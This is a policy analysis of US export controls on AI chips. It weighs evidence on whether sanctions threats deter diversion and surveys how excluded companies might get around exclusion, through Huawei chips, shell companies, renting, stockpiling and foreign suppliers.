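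The broad pattern fits the idea that the threat of US sanctions deters countries from seeking nuclear weapons. According to Nicholas Miller of Brown University, nearly a dozen countries began weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple did so afterwards. However, countries that depend on the United States often have its protection too, and may want a bomb less for that reason rather than because of sanctions. Miller's best answer to this objection is the timing. In his doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation* (2014), he reports that dependent countries were less likely to seek weapons once the sanctions policies were in place, and that this deterrent effect largely accounts for the fall in new programmes. South Korea and Taiwan also gave up programmes they had started, despite facing dangerous neighbours.

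Other barriers rose in the same period, including tighter export rules among the main nuclear suppliers, and no statistical study can fully separate their effects from those of sanctions. Still, in a roundtable published by ISSF, a forum for research on international security, Julia MacDonald called the emphasis on American sanctions in Miller's later book "convincing".

The threats that Miller studied went well beyond nuclear fuel. South Korea and Taiwan risked losing military and economic support from the United States, their protector, which is a far heavier loss than AI chips. His case studies of Pakistan and Taiwan are more relevant to chips. They suggest that a threat can stop an existing nuclear programme if the government depends on the United States and had underestimated the chance of sanctions. Likewise, a host government that had assumed the United States would never act on chip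 diversion might change course quickly once it saw that it was wrong. A government that had expected the penalty and tolerated smuggling anyway would be much harder to persuade.

### Threatened and imposed sanctions in large datasets

The standard collection of economic sanctions cases, by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott, put the success rate at 34 per cent between 1900 and 1990. But only five of its 116 cases ended at the threat stage, before sanctions were imposed. Drezner (2003) argues in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* that researchers were therefore missing most of the successes. A government that would rather give way than suffer sanctions has good reason to do so before they begin, so the sanctions that countries do impose tend to fall on governments that have already decided to resist.

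To test this, Drezner used 195 cases in which the United States had threatened or imposed sanctions over trade barriers, labour standards or environmental rules. He chose these disputes because American law sets a formal procedure for such threats, so they leave a record even when no sanctions follow. He counted a case as a success only if the other government made substantial concessions and carried them out.

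| Dispute | Cases with a threat only | Success rate | Cases with sanctions imposed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade barriers | 71 | 56% | 15 | 33% |
| Labour standards | 26 | 58% | 7 | 0% |
| Environmental rules | 38 | 92% | 38 | 53% |
| All | 135 | 67% | 60 | 42% |

Even without the environmental cases, where threats had a very high success rate, threats succeeded 57 per cent of the time and imposed sanctions 23 per cent. In several of the environmental cases, the target gave way within days of the sanctions starting, apparently because it had thought the threat was a bluff.

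It would be a mistake to expect threats over chips to succeed two-thirds of the time, because that figure reflects disputes over matters such as fishing nets and import quotas, which rarely affect a government's security. Drezner replies that higher stakes should lower the success rates of both threats and imposed sanctions, leaving threats more successful. This defends his comparison well, but it doesn't justify applying the 67 per cent figure to a security dispute.

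A much larger dataset shows a smaller advantage for threats. Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi (2014), in *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005*, collected 1,412 cases from around the world, including security disputes. Sanctions were imposed in 845 of them. The target gave way at least partly in 37.5 per cent of the cases with a known outcome. The success rate rises to 56 per cent if negotiated settlements also count as successes.

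On the broader definition, 262 successes came at the threat stage and 314 after sanctions had begun. If every case with an unknown outcome counts as a failure, the success rate is about 46 per cent for threats alone and 37 per cent for imposed sanctions. Threats still have the higher rate, but the gap is 9 percentage points, compared with the 25 Drezner found. The gap doesn't show that stopping at a threat is the better policy, because the governments that gave way early were probably easier to persuade. They may also have given way because they had seen sanctions imposed on others.

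Even this dataset must miss many successful threats, because Morgan and colleagues found their cases by searching news archives and reference works. The United States froze licences for all of Finland and won most of what it wanted, but the dispute stayed out of the press at the time, so their search would probably have missed it. Both governments had reason to keep quiet, since Finland wanted to look neutral and the United States cared more about getting the controls than about getting credit for them.

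Morgan and colleagues also leave out standing threats in law against countries that have never broken the rule in question. Including them would make threats look far more successful than they are, because most countries were never going to build a bomb or sponsor terrorists. The November rule's warning to countries that "tolerate evasion" is such a threat. If Vietnam, for example, has little chip smuggling next year, the warning may have worked, or there may never have been much smuggling to stop.

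Walentek, Broere and colleagues (2021), in *Success of economic sanctions threats*, used the same dataset to study when threats work. Threats were much more successful when the expected cost to the target was higher, as judged by the dataset's compilers from news reports. A threat to withhold chips is therefore more likely to work against a country with a large data centre industry. Threats also did better relative to imposed sanctions when the two countries had close diplomatic ties, measured by their networks of alliances, probably because friendly governments read each other's intentions more accurately. Malaysia, Singapore and Indonesia have no formal alliance with the United States, so they may find it harder to tell how serious Washington is.

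Sanctions by several countries together also succeeded more often than those by one country alone (51 per cent compared with 31 per cent on the narrower definition). Part of that gap may exist because governments find it easier to agree on sanctions against weak or isolated targets.

### Where AI chips differ

The Cold War neutrals are the best guide to what a threat over chips could achieve. The United States wanted their governments to police companies that American officials could not easily reach, and those governments wanted American technology for their own industries, as is the case with Malaysia today. Austria, Sweden, Switzerland and Finland all tightened their export controls.

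However, a freeze on American licences threatened almost every modern industry those countries had. Sweden's civil preparedness board thought an American embargo would return the country to the "horse and carriage" era. A country cut off only from AI chips would lose data centres and the investment that comes with them, but its factories and telephone networks would keep running. BIS could make a threat closer to the older one by lowering a country's status in the export-control system, which would restrict other goods too.

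China, the forbidden buyer now, is also better placed than the Soviet Union was to replace American supplies. The Soviet Union bought and stole Western electronics because it could not make its own to the same standard, so it could hardly offer Finland a substitute for American computers. China makes AI chips and has strong reasons to sell them to a country that Washington has cut off. Its chips are worse than Nvidia's, but even an inferior alternative makes an American threat less frightening to a host government.

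Washington also dealt with the neutrals more discreetly than it now deals with Southeast Asia. The Swiss made an oral agreement, the Austrians left a 12-page memorandum unsigned and the Finns exchanged unpublished letters. Each government could tell its voters that it was still fully neutral. The November rule publicly names five countries, which makes the threat clearer to companies but makes it harder for a minister in Kuala Lumpur or Jakarta to give way without appearing to obey a foreign power. Private talks could still settle how each country enforces the rule.

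Researchers might eventually adapt Miller's method to measure the threat's effect on chip diversion. They could compare countries that depend heavily on American chips with countries that depend on them less, before and after November 2026. If the threat works, diversion should fall most in the countries that are most dependent. However, chip smuggling is harder to track than a nuclear programme, which is large and which intelligence agencies usually find eventually. Estimates of smuggling are so uncertain that a substantial fall in one country could go unnoticed.

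## Replacement chips, shell companies and other ways around exclusion

An excluded company loses only the business it can't save by other means. It can buy chips from a seller outside American control or keep getting American chips through someone else. In late 2026, few companies can buy good replacements for American chips. How easily a company can keep getting American chips depends on what it uses them for and who will help it.

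### What Huawei can supply

The main alternative to Nvidia's chips is the Ascend line from the Chinese electronics company Huawei. According to Epoch AI's *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), Huawei's 2026 flagship, the Ascend 950, has about half the computing power of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022, and a seventh that of Nvidia's B300. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia about 6 million. Huawei would then produce roughly a twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia.

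Huawei's chips for the year add up to about 750,000 H100-equivalents, counting each as half an H100. Epoch AI's median estimate of all the computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025 was 660,000 H100-equivalents. A year's output from China's leading AI chip designer would therefore do little more than replace that smuggled computing power.

Huawei's manufacturing partner, SMIC, can't pack transistors as densely as TSMC because export controls keep the most advanced lithography machines out of China. Huawei compensates by connecting more chips. It plans systems of 8,192 chips, while Nvidia connects 72 in a rack at full speed. But distant chips in Huawei's systems exchange data more slowly than neighbouring ones. Huawei also lacks high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) identified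 this memory as the bottleneck in Huawei's production.

Somala and Bye expect Huawei to remain about four years behind until 2030. Huawei hopes to gain ground by stacking layers of circuitry, but it won't do this in Ascend chips until 2030, and Nvidia reportedly plans to do it in 2028. Software is another obstacle. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for training for at least a few more years. When they can't get Western chips, they can still train on Chinese ones at a higher cost.

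A company outside China may not be able to buy Ascend chips at all. HardverFokusz.hu's *Huawei* (2026) reports that Huawei can't fully meet demand, keeps its chips mainly for the Chinese market and plans hardly any exports. Three weeks earlier, The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reported that Huawei was exploring markets such as Malaysia and Egypt. Huawei may export a few chips as a showcase, but these would not keep an excluded data centre company in business. In May 2025, BIS warned that using Ascend chips could break US export rules, which gives a buyer's bank and customers a reason to object.

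If the invented cloud company replaced each B300 with one Ascend 950, and its profit fell in proportion to its computing power, it would keep about 14 per cent of the business it would otherwise lose. To deter it, the chance of a three-year exclusion would then have to be 60 per cent, up from 51 per cent. Certain exclusion would still deter the company unless it could replace about 49 per cent or more of the lost business.

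### Beijing's limits on American chips

Chinese companies can get Ascend chips more easily, and their own government also restricts how many American chips they can buy. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong in early November because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. An H200 does about as many calculations per second as an H100, so the stored chips had around four-fifths of the computing power that Huawei will produce all year.

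Beijing had approved about 10,000 H200s each for several large internet companies. Approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips. Officials wanted companies to use Chinese chips first for running finished models. Tang and Tran also mention a reported "70:30" ratio that ties some import approvals to purchases of Chinese chips.

BIS can't do much harm to a Chinese company by withholding an H200 that Beijing would have stopped at the border, though the company may still want the chip badly. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China, about three times its price a year earlier. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports that Tencent and Alibaba have warned of delays and possible cuts to their expansion plans.

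BIS may have more leverage from weaker chips that comply with the export rules. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, with a combined list price above $35 billion. If BIS put one of these companies on the Entity List, that company could lose its share of the order, assuming Beijing would have let the cards in.

Beijing probably wants to end this dependence but can't do it yet. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, takes this view in a commentary described in EconoTimes' *China Seeks to Push Out Nvidia but Still Needs U.S. AI Chips*. If Heritage is right, the threat of exclusion will have less force against Chinese companies as Chinese chip production grows, whether or not BIS uses it.

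### New companies and resellers

The owners of a blacklisted company can start another under a different name. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, says in rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* that smugglers can set up a shell company online within days for as little as a few thousand dollars. He was criticising an exemption in the AI Diffusion Rule that would have let each company in a middle-tier country buy up to 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, with no limit for the country as a whole. Ten shell companies could have bought 17,000 a year. Burga wanted to lower the limit to 200 in risky countries for chips without approved security features, so a smuggler would have needed 85 companies to buy as many.

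Excluding a company does not exclude a new one set up to replace it, but BIS can make the switch harder. It can name owners and managers in a denial order, so that the penalty still applies to them at a new company. In 2024 it also began putting addresses on the Entity List, starting with eight in Hong Kong that many shell companies had used. In Malaysia and the other countries where exporters now need a licence, BIS can refuse to license sales to a new company until it sees a real data centre and real customers. In countries without such a requirement, the seller has to recognise that the new company is replacing an excluded one.

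An excluded buyer can also use a reseller that hides who the buyer is. Northwestern Polytechnical University, which has close ties to China's armed forces, bought H200s in October 2026 although it was on a US blacklist. *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite U.S. blacklist, records show* (2026) describes procurement records that show the purchase. Global Times' *China opposes US overstretching national security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions* (2026) puts the purchase at "several" chips and quotes a foreign ministry spokesperson who said she was not aware of the case.

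Several chips are too few to train a frontier model, but the sale shows how little a listing does once chips are on sale inside China. The university has no American licence to lose, and a Chinese dealer breaks no Chinese law by selling to it. If the H200s came from a licensed shipment, BIS could still penalise the company that supplied the dealer by refusing its next licence, but only if investigators could trace the chips back to that company.

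### The suspended rule on affiliates

The Entity List names companies one by one. A listed company's subsidiary is legally separate, so exporters can usually supply it unless BIS has listed it too, though the connection is a warning sign. In September 2025 BIS tried to close this gap with the Affiliates Rule, which extends Entity List restrictions to any company at least 50 per cent owned by listed parties, directly or through other companies. Stakes held by different listed owners are added together, so a company owned 30 per cent by one and 20 per cent by another would be covered.

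Under the rule, an exporter has to check the list for the customer's name and also find out who owns the customer, which is difficult where ownership records are secret. A company on the list could also cut its stake to 49 per cent, or put the shares in a relative's name.

The rule would make less difference to AI chips than to most goods, because exporters already need a licence to supply advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary anywhere in the world. It would matter more for a listed group based outside China, such as Megaspeed. While the rule is suspended, an unlisted subsidiary of such a group could still buy AI chips lawfully if it were in a country where exporters need no licence.

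BIS suspended the rule for a year in November 2025 after trade talks with China, as Caixin's *美国暂停50%股权穿透监管规则一年 一家中国实体移出"实体清单* (2025) reported. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) then extended the suspension until 10 January 2027. On the day the extension took effect, Beijing said it would keep its own export controls on 16 American entities suspended for two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

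DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) treats the American extension as part of the trade truce. Washington was therefore willing to leave open a known way around the Entity List in return for concessions unrelated to diversion. A listed company can't count on this gap lasting beyond January, but it has good reason to use it before then.

### Renting and stockpiling

Renting chips can replace nearly everything an AI developer loses through exclusion, because the developer needs computing power more than it needs to own chips. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) cites a Financial Times report that two Chinese AI companies under US sanctions, iFlytek and SenseTime, had used A100 chips through a cloud provider. An excluded cloud company gains less from renting, because it has to pay a competitor's profit margin before it can earn its own.

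The November 2026 licence requirement covers large rentals to Chinese companies but not to an excluded company based in, for example, Singapore. The Entity List restricts the supply of goods, so it doesn't cover renting computing power. A denial order might go further, since its standard wording also bars the company from benefiting from deals in exported American goods. BIS's surest option is to threaten the data centre company that rents out the chips, because it could still lose its own supply.

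Even Chinese companies could avoid the requirement by splitting their computing among several data centres. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s, so ten unconnected data centres could each stay just below it and together supply the equivalent of nearly 7,600. Tang and Tran report that some experts they consulted would set thresholds ten times lower to counter this. Slow connections between sites make splitting the work a poor way to train one large model, but they matter much less for running trained models.

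A company can also stockpile chips before a penalty, and Gupta and colleagues found that Chinese firms do so whenever they expect new restrictions. In the most important example, Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Huawei can build those chips into Ascend processors, which other excluded companies can then buy.

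A threat with a deadline may encourage stockpiling. A data centre operator that doesn't intend to get a licence for its large Chinese customers by 17 February 2027 has a strong incentive to order as many chips as it can before then, though it would have to hide its plans from the seller. Buyers had less time to stockpile before the rule itself took effect, three days after BIS made it public.

### Mahan Air

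Mahan Air, a privately owned Iranian airline, shows how long an excluded company can keep getting what it needs. In March 2008, BIS issued a temporary denial order against it after finding that the airline had knowingly re-exported three Boeing 747s to Iran and was preparing to re-export three more. BIS has repeatedly renewed the order, which has been in force for more than 18 years.

Mahan kept buying aircraft through intermediaries. In 2015 it obtained nine used Airbus jets with help from Al-Naser Airlines, an Iraqi carrier. The jets were European, but they contained enough American parts to fall under US rules. BIS added Al-Naser to the order that May, after the jets had gone to Mahan. In July 2025, news outlets reported that five used Boeing 777s had reached Iran through Cambodia and were meant for Mahan.

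The denial order has still done Mahan some harm. The airline has had to rely on old aircraft, pay intermediaries and find parts without the manufacturers' support. It also lost a Boeing 747 that it had passed to a Venezuelan cargo airline without American permission. Argentina grounded the plane in 2022, and the United States later took it to Florida and scrapped it. Nobody can say how much of Mahan's trouble comes from the order, because the United States also has a broad embargo on Iran and several European countries have banned the airline for other reasons.

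Chips would be easier to smuggle than aircraft. Anyone can follow an airliner's flights online, while a server fits in a van and can run for years in a locked room. But an old aircraft can fly the same route as a new one, whereas an AI company still using H100s would need about three and a half of them to match one B300, by Somala and Bye's figures. An excluded AI company could probably survive, as Mahan has, but it would struggle to compete with companies that get each new generation of chips.

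Mahan Air is a better guide to how an excluded Chinese laboratory might behave than to how a Malaysian cloud company might. Iran's government wanted the airline to keep flying, and the airline had little hope of getting American supplies legally. A Malaysian company with honest customers and foreign lenders would find it much harder to operate with smuggled equipment.

### Other countries as suppliers

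Al-Naser could help Mahan because it still had access to a market that Mahan had lost. *Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement* (1994), a study by Avner Greif, Paul Milgrom and Barry Weingast of medieval merchants and the rulers they traded with, explains why such offers are hard to stop. A ruler gained from foreign trade but could also rob the merchants who brought it. He lost little if one victim stayed away and a great deal if all the merchants did, but a full boycott also gave him a strong reason to offer generous terms to the first merchant who came back.

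A boycott therefore worked only if the merchants could punish those who broke it. In 1284, German trading towns stopped selling food to Norway. The resulting famine made smuggling so profitable that the towns had to post ships in the Danish straits to enforce the boycott.

BIS can legally require American companies to stop selling to an excluded buyer, a power Nvidia lacked when it stopped selling to Megaspeed. BIS can also restrict many foreign sellers through the foreign direct product rule, which covers certain goods made abroad with American technology or equipment. According to Morrison Foerster, the foreign direct product rule still applies worldwide to advanced chips after the November rule. A foreign company that supplied an excluded buyer could itself lose access to American technology.

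To build good replacements, China would need companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. TSMC could manufacture chips for Chinese designers. Samsung and SK Hynix make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, and ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines. Japanese companies supply other essential equipment and materials. If any of these countries sold freely to China, Huawei could make more or better chips, and other excluded companies might eventually be able to buy them.

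So far their governments have mostly followed Washington, though not always quickly or completely. Japan and the Netherlands introduced licences for some advanced chipmaking equipment in 2023. Taiwan began requiring permission for exports of strategic goods to Huawei and SMIC in 2025. American rules have restricted South Korean sales of high-bandwidth memory to China since December 2024, but Gupta and colleagues cite a report that Chinese firms were already stockpiling Samsung's chips in the summer of 2024.

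These governments have agreed to restrict China, but they might not help punish Malaysia for tolerating smuggling. The United States could keep Nvidia's chips out of Malaysia by itself, even though TSMC makes them in Taiwan. It would have more trouble blocking AI chips that were designed by South Korean start-ups, such as Rebellions, and weren't covered by American rules. Those companies sell far fewer chips than Nvidia, but a shortage in Malaysia would give them a chance to grow.

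The United States also has to observe any boycott it asks others to join. After it allowed H200 sales to China, a Dutch or Japanese minister could fairly ask why their own companies should give up Chinese orders. Allies would have a better reason to join an exclusion if the United States showed them the evidence and agreed with them in advance on the conditions for ending it. Otherwise, they might turn away business only for the United States to settle the case, as it did with ZTE.

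### Whether exclusion drives buyers away

Critics of the controls argue that each use of exclusion weakens the next by giving buyers more reason to find other suppliers. Turkey began building its own arms industry after the American embargo of the 1970s. CSIS thinks intrusive controls on chips could have a similar effect. It points out that Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered buying American F-35 fighters, partly because of US control over the software. Burga warns that broad bans encourage manufacturers to design American parts out of their products.

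Jensen Huang made the commercial version of this argument as Nvidia's chief executive. In April 2026, he said that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Huang had a financial interest in the argument, since Nvidia stood to make billions from sales to China. But investors also expect the controls to help Chinese suppliers. Shares in companies that supply Chinese AI chipmakers rose sharply after the latest restrictions, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chip Stocks Rally as US Export Curbs Spur Demand* (2026).

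*Whack-a-Chip*, an earlier critique of the controls, showed that Tencent had trained Hunyuan-Large, then among the best openly available models, on Nvidia's weaker H20 chip. Tencent used a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the model processes each piece of text, and stored numbers with fewer digits to save memory and time. Gupta and colleagues concluded that better software was eroding the advantage the controls were supposed to protect.

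This is good evidence against controls that block only the strongest chips, but weaker evidence against exclusion, because a company cut off from Nvidia altogether would also lose the H20, which is an American chip. The same paper predicted that China's greatest difficulty with its own chips would be writing software good enough to use them.

Defenders reply that buyers have no other adequate supplier to switch to. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, argued that Huawei was falling further behind American chipmakers. It estimated that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best and would be seventeen times as powerful by 2027. Chinese chipmakers may gain customers from the controls, but Huawei already has more customers than it can supply.

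Selling more chips to China may not keep it dependent either. Tang and Tran saw no sign that reopening H200 sales had changed Beijing's plans to replace American technology. They also warn that every extra condition on a sale can shorten how long American companies stay influential in China. So the United States may gradually lose its leverage over Chinese buyers whatever it does, though harsh controls could speed this up.

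Outside China, the defenders have the better argument for now. A Malaysian data centre company would give up most of its computing power by switching to Ascend chips, and it has little reason to do so if BIS excludes only companies that break the rules. The critics' argument is stronger when BIS restricts a whole country, because a company there can't protect itself by obeying the rules. It might buy a few Ascend servers so its engineers could learn the software, which would cost little and make a later exclusion less damaging.
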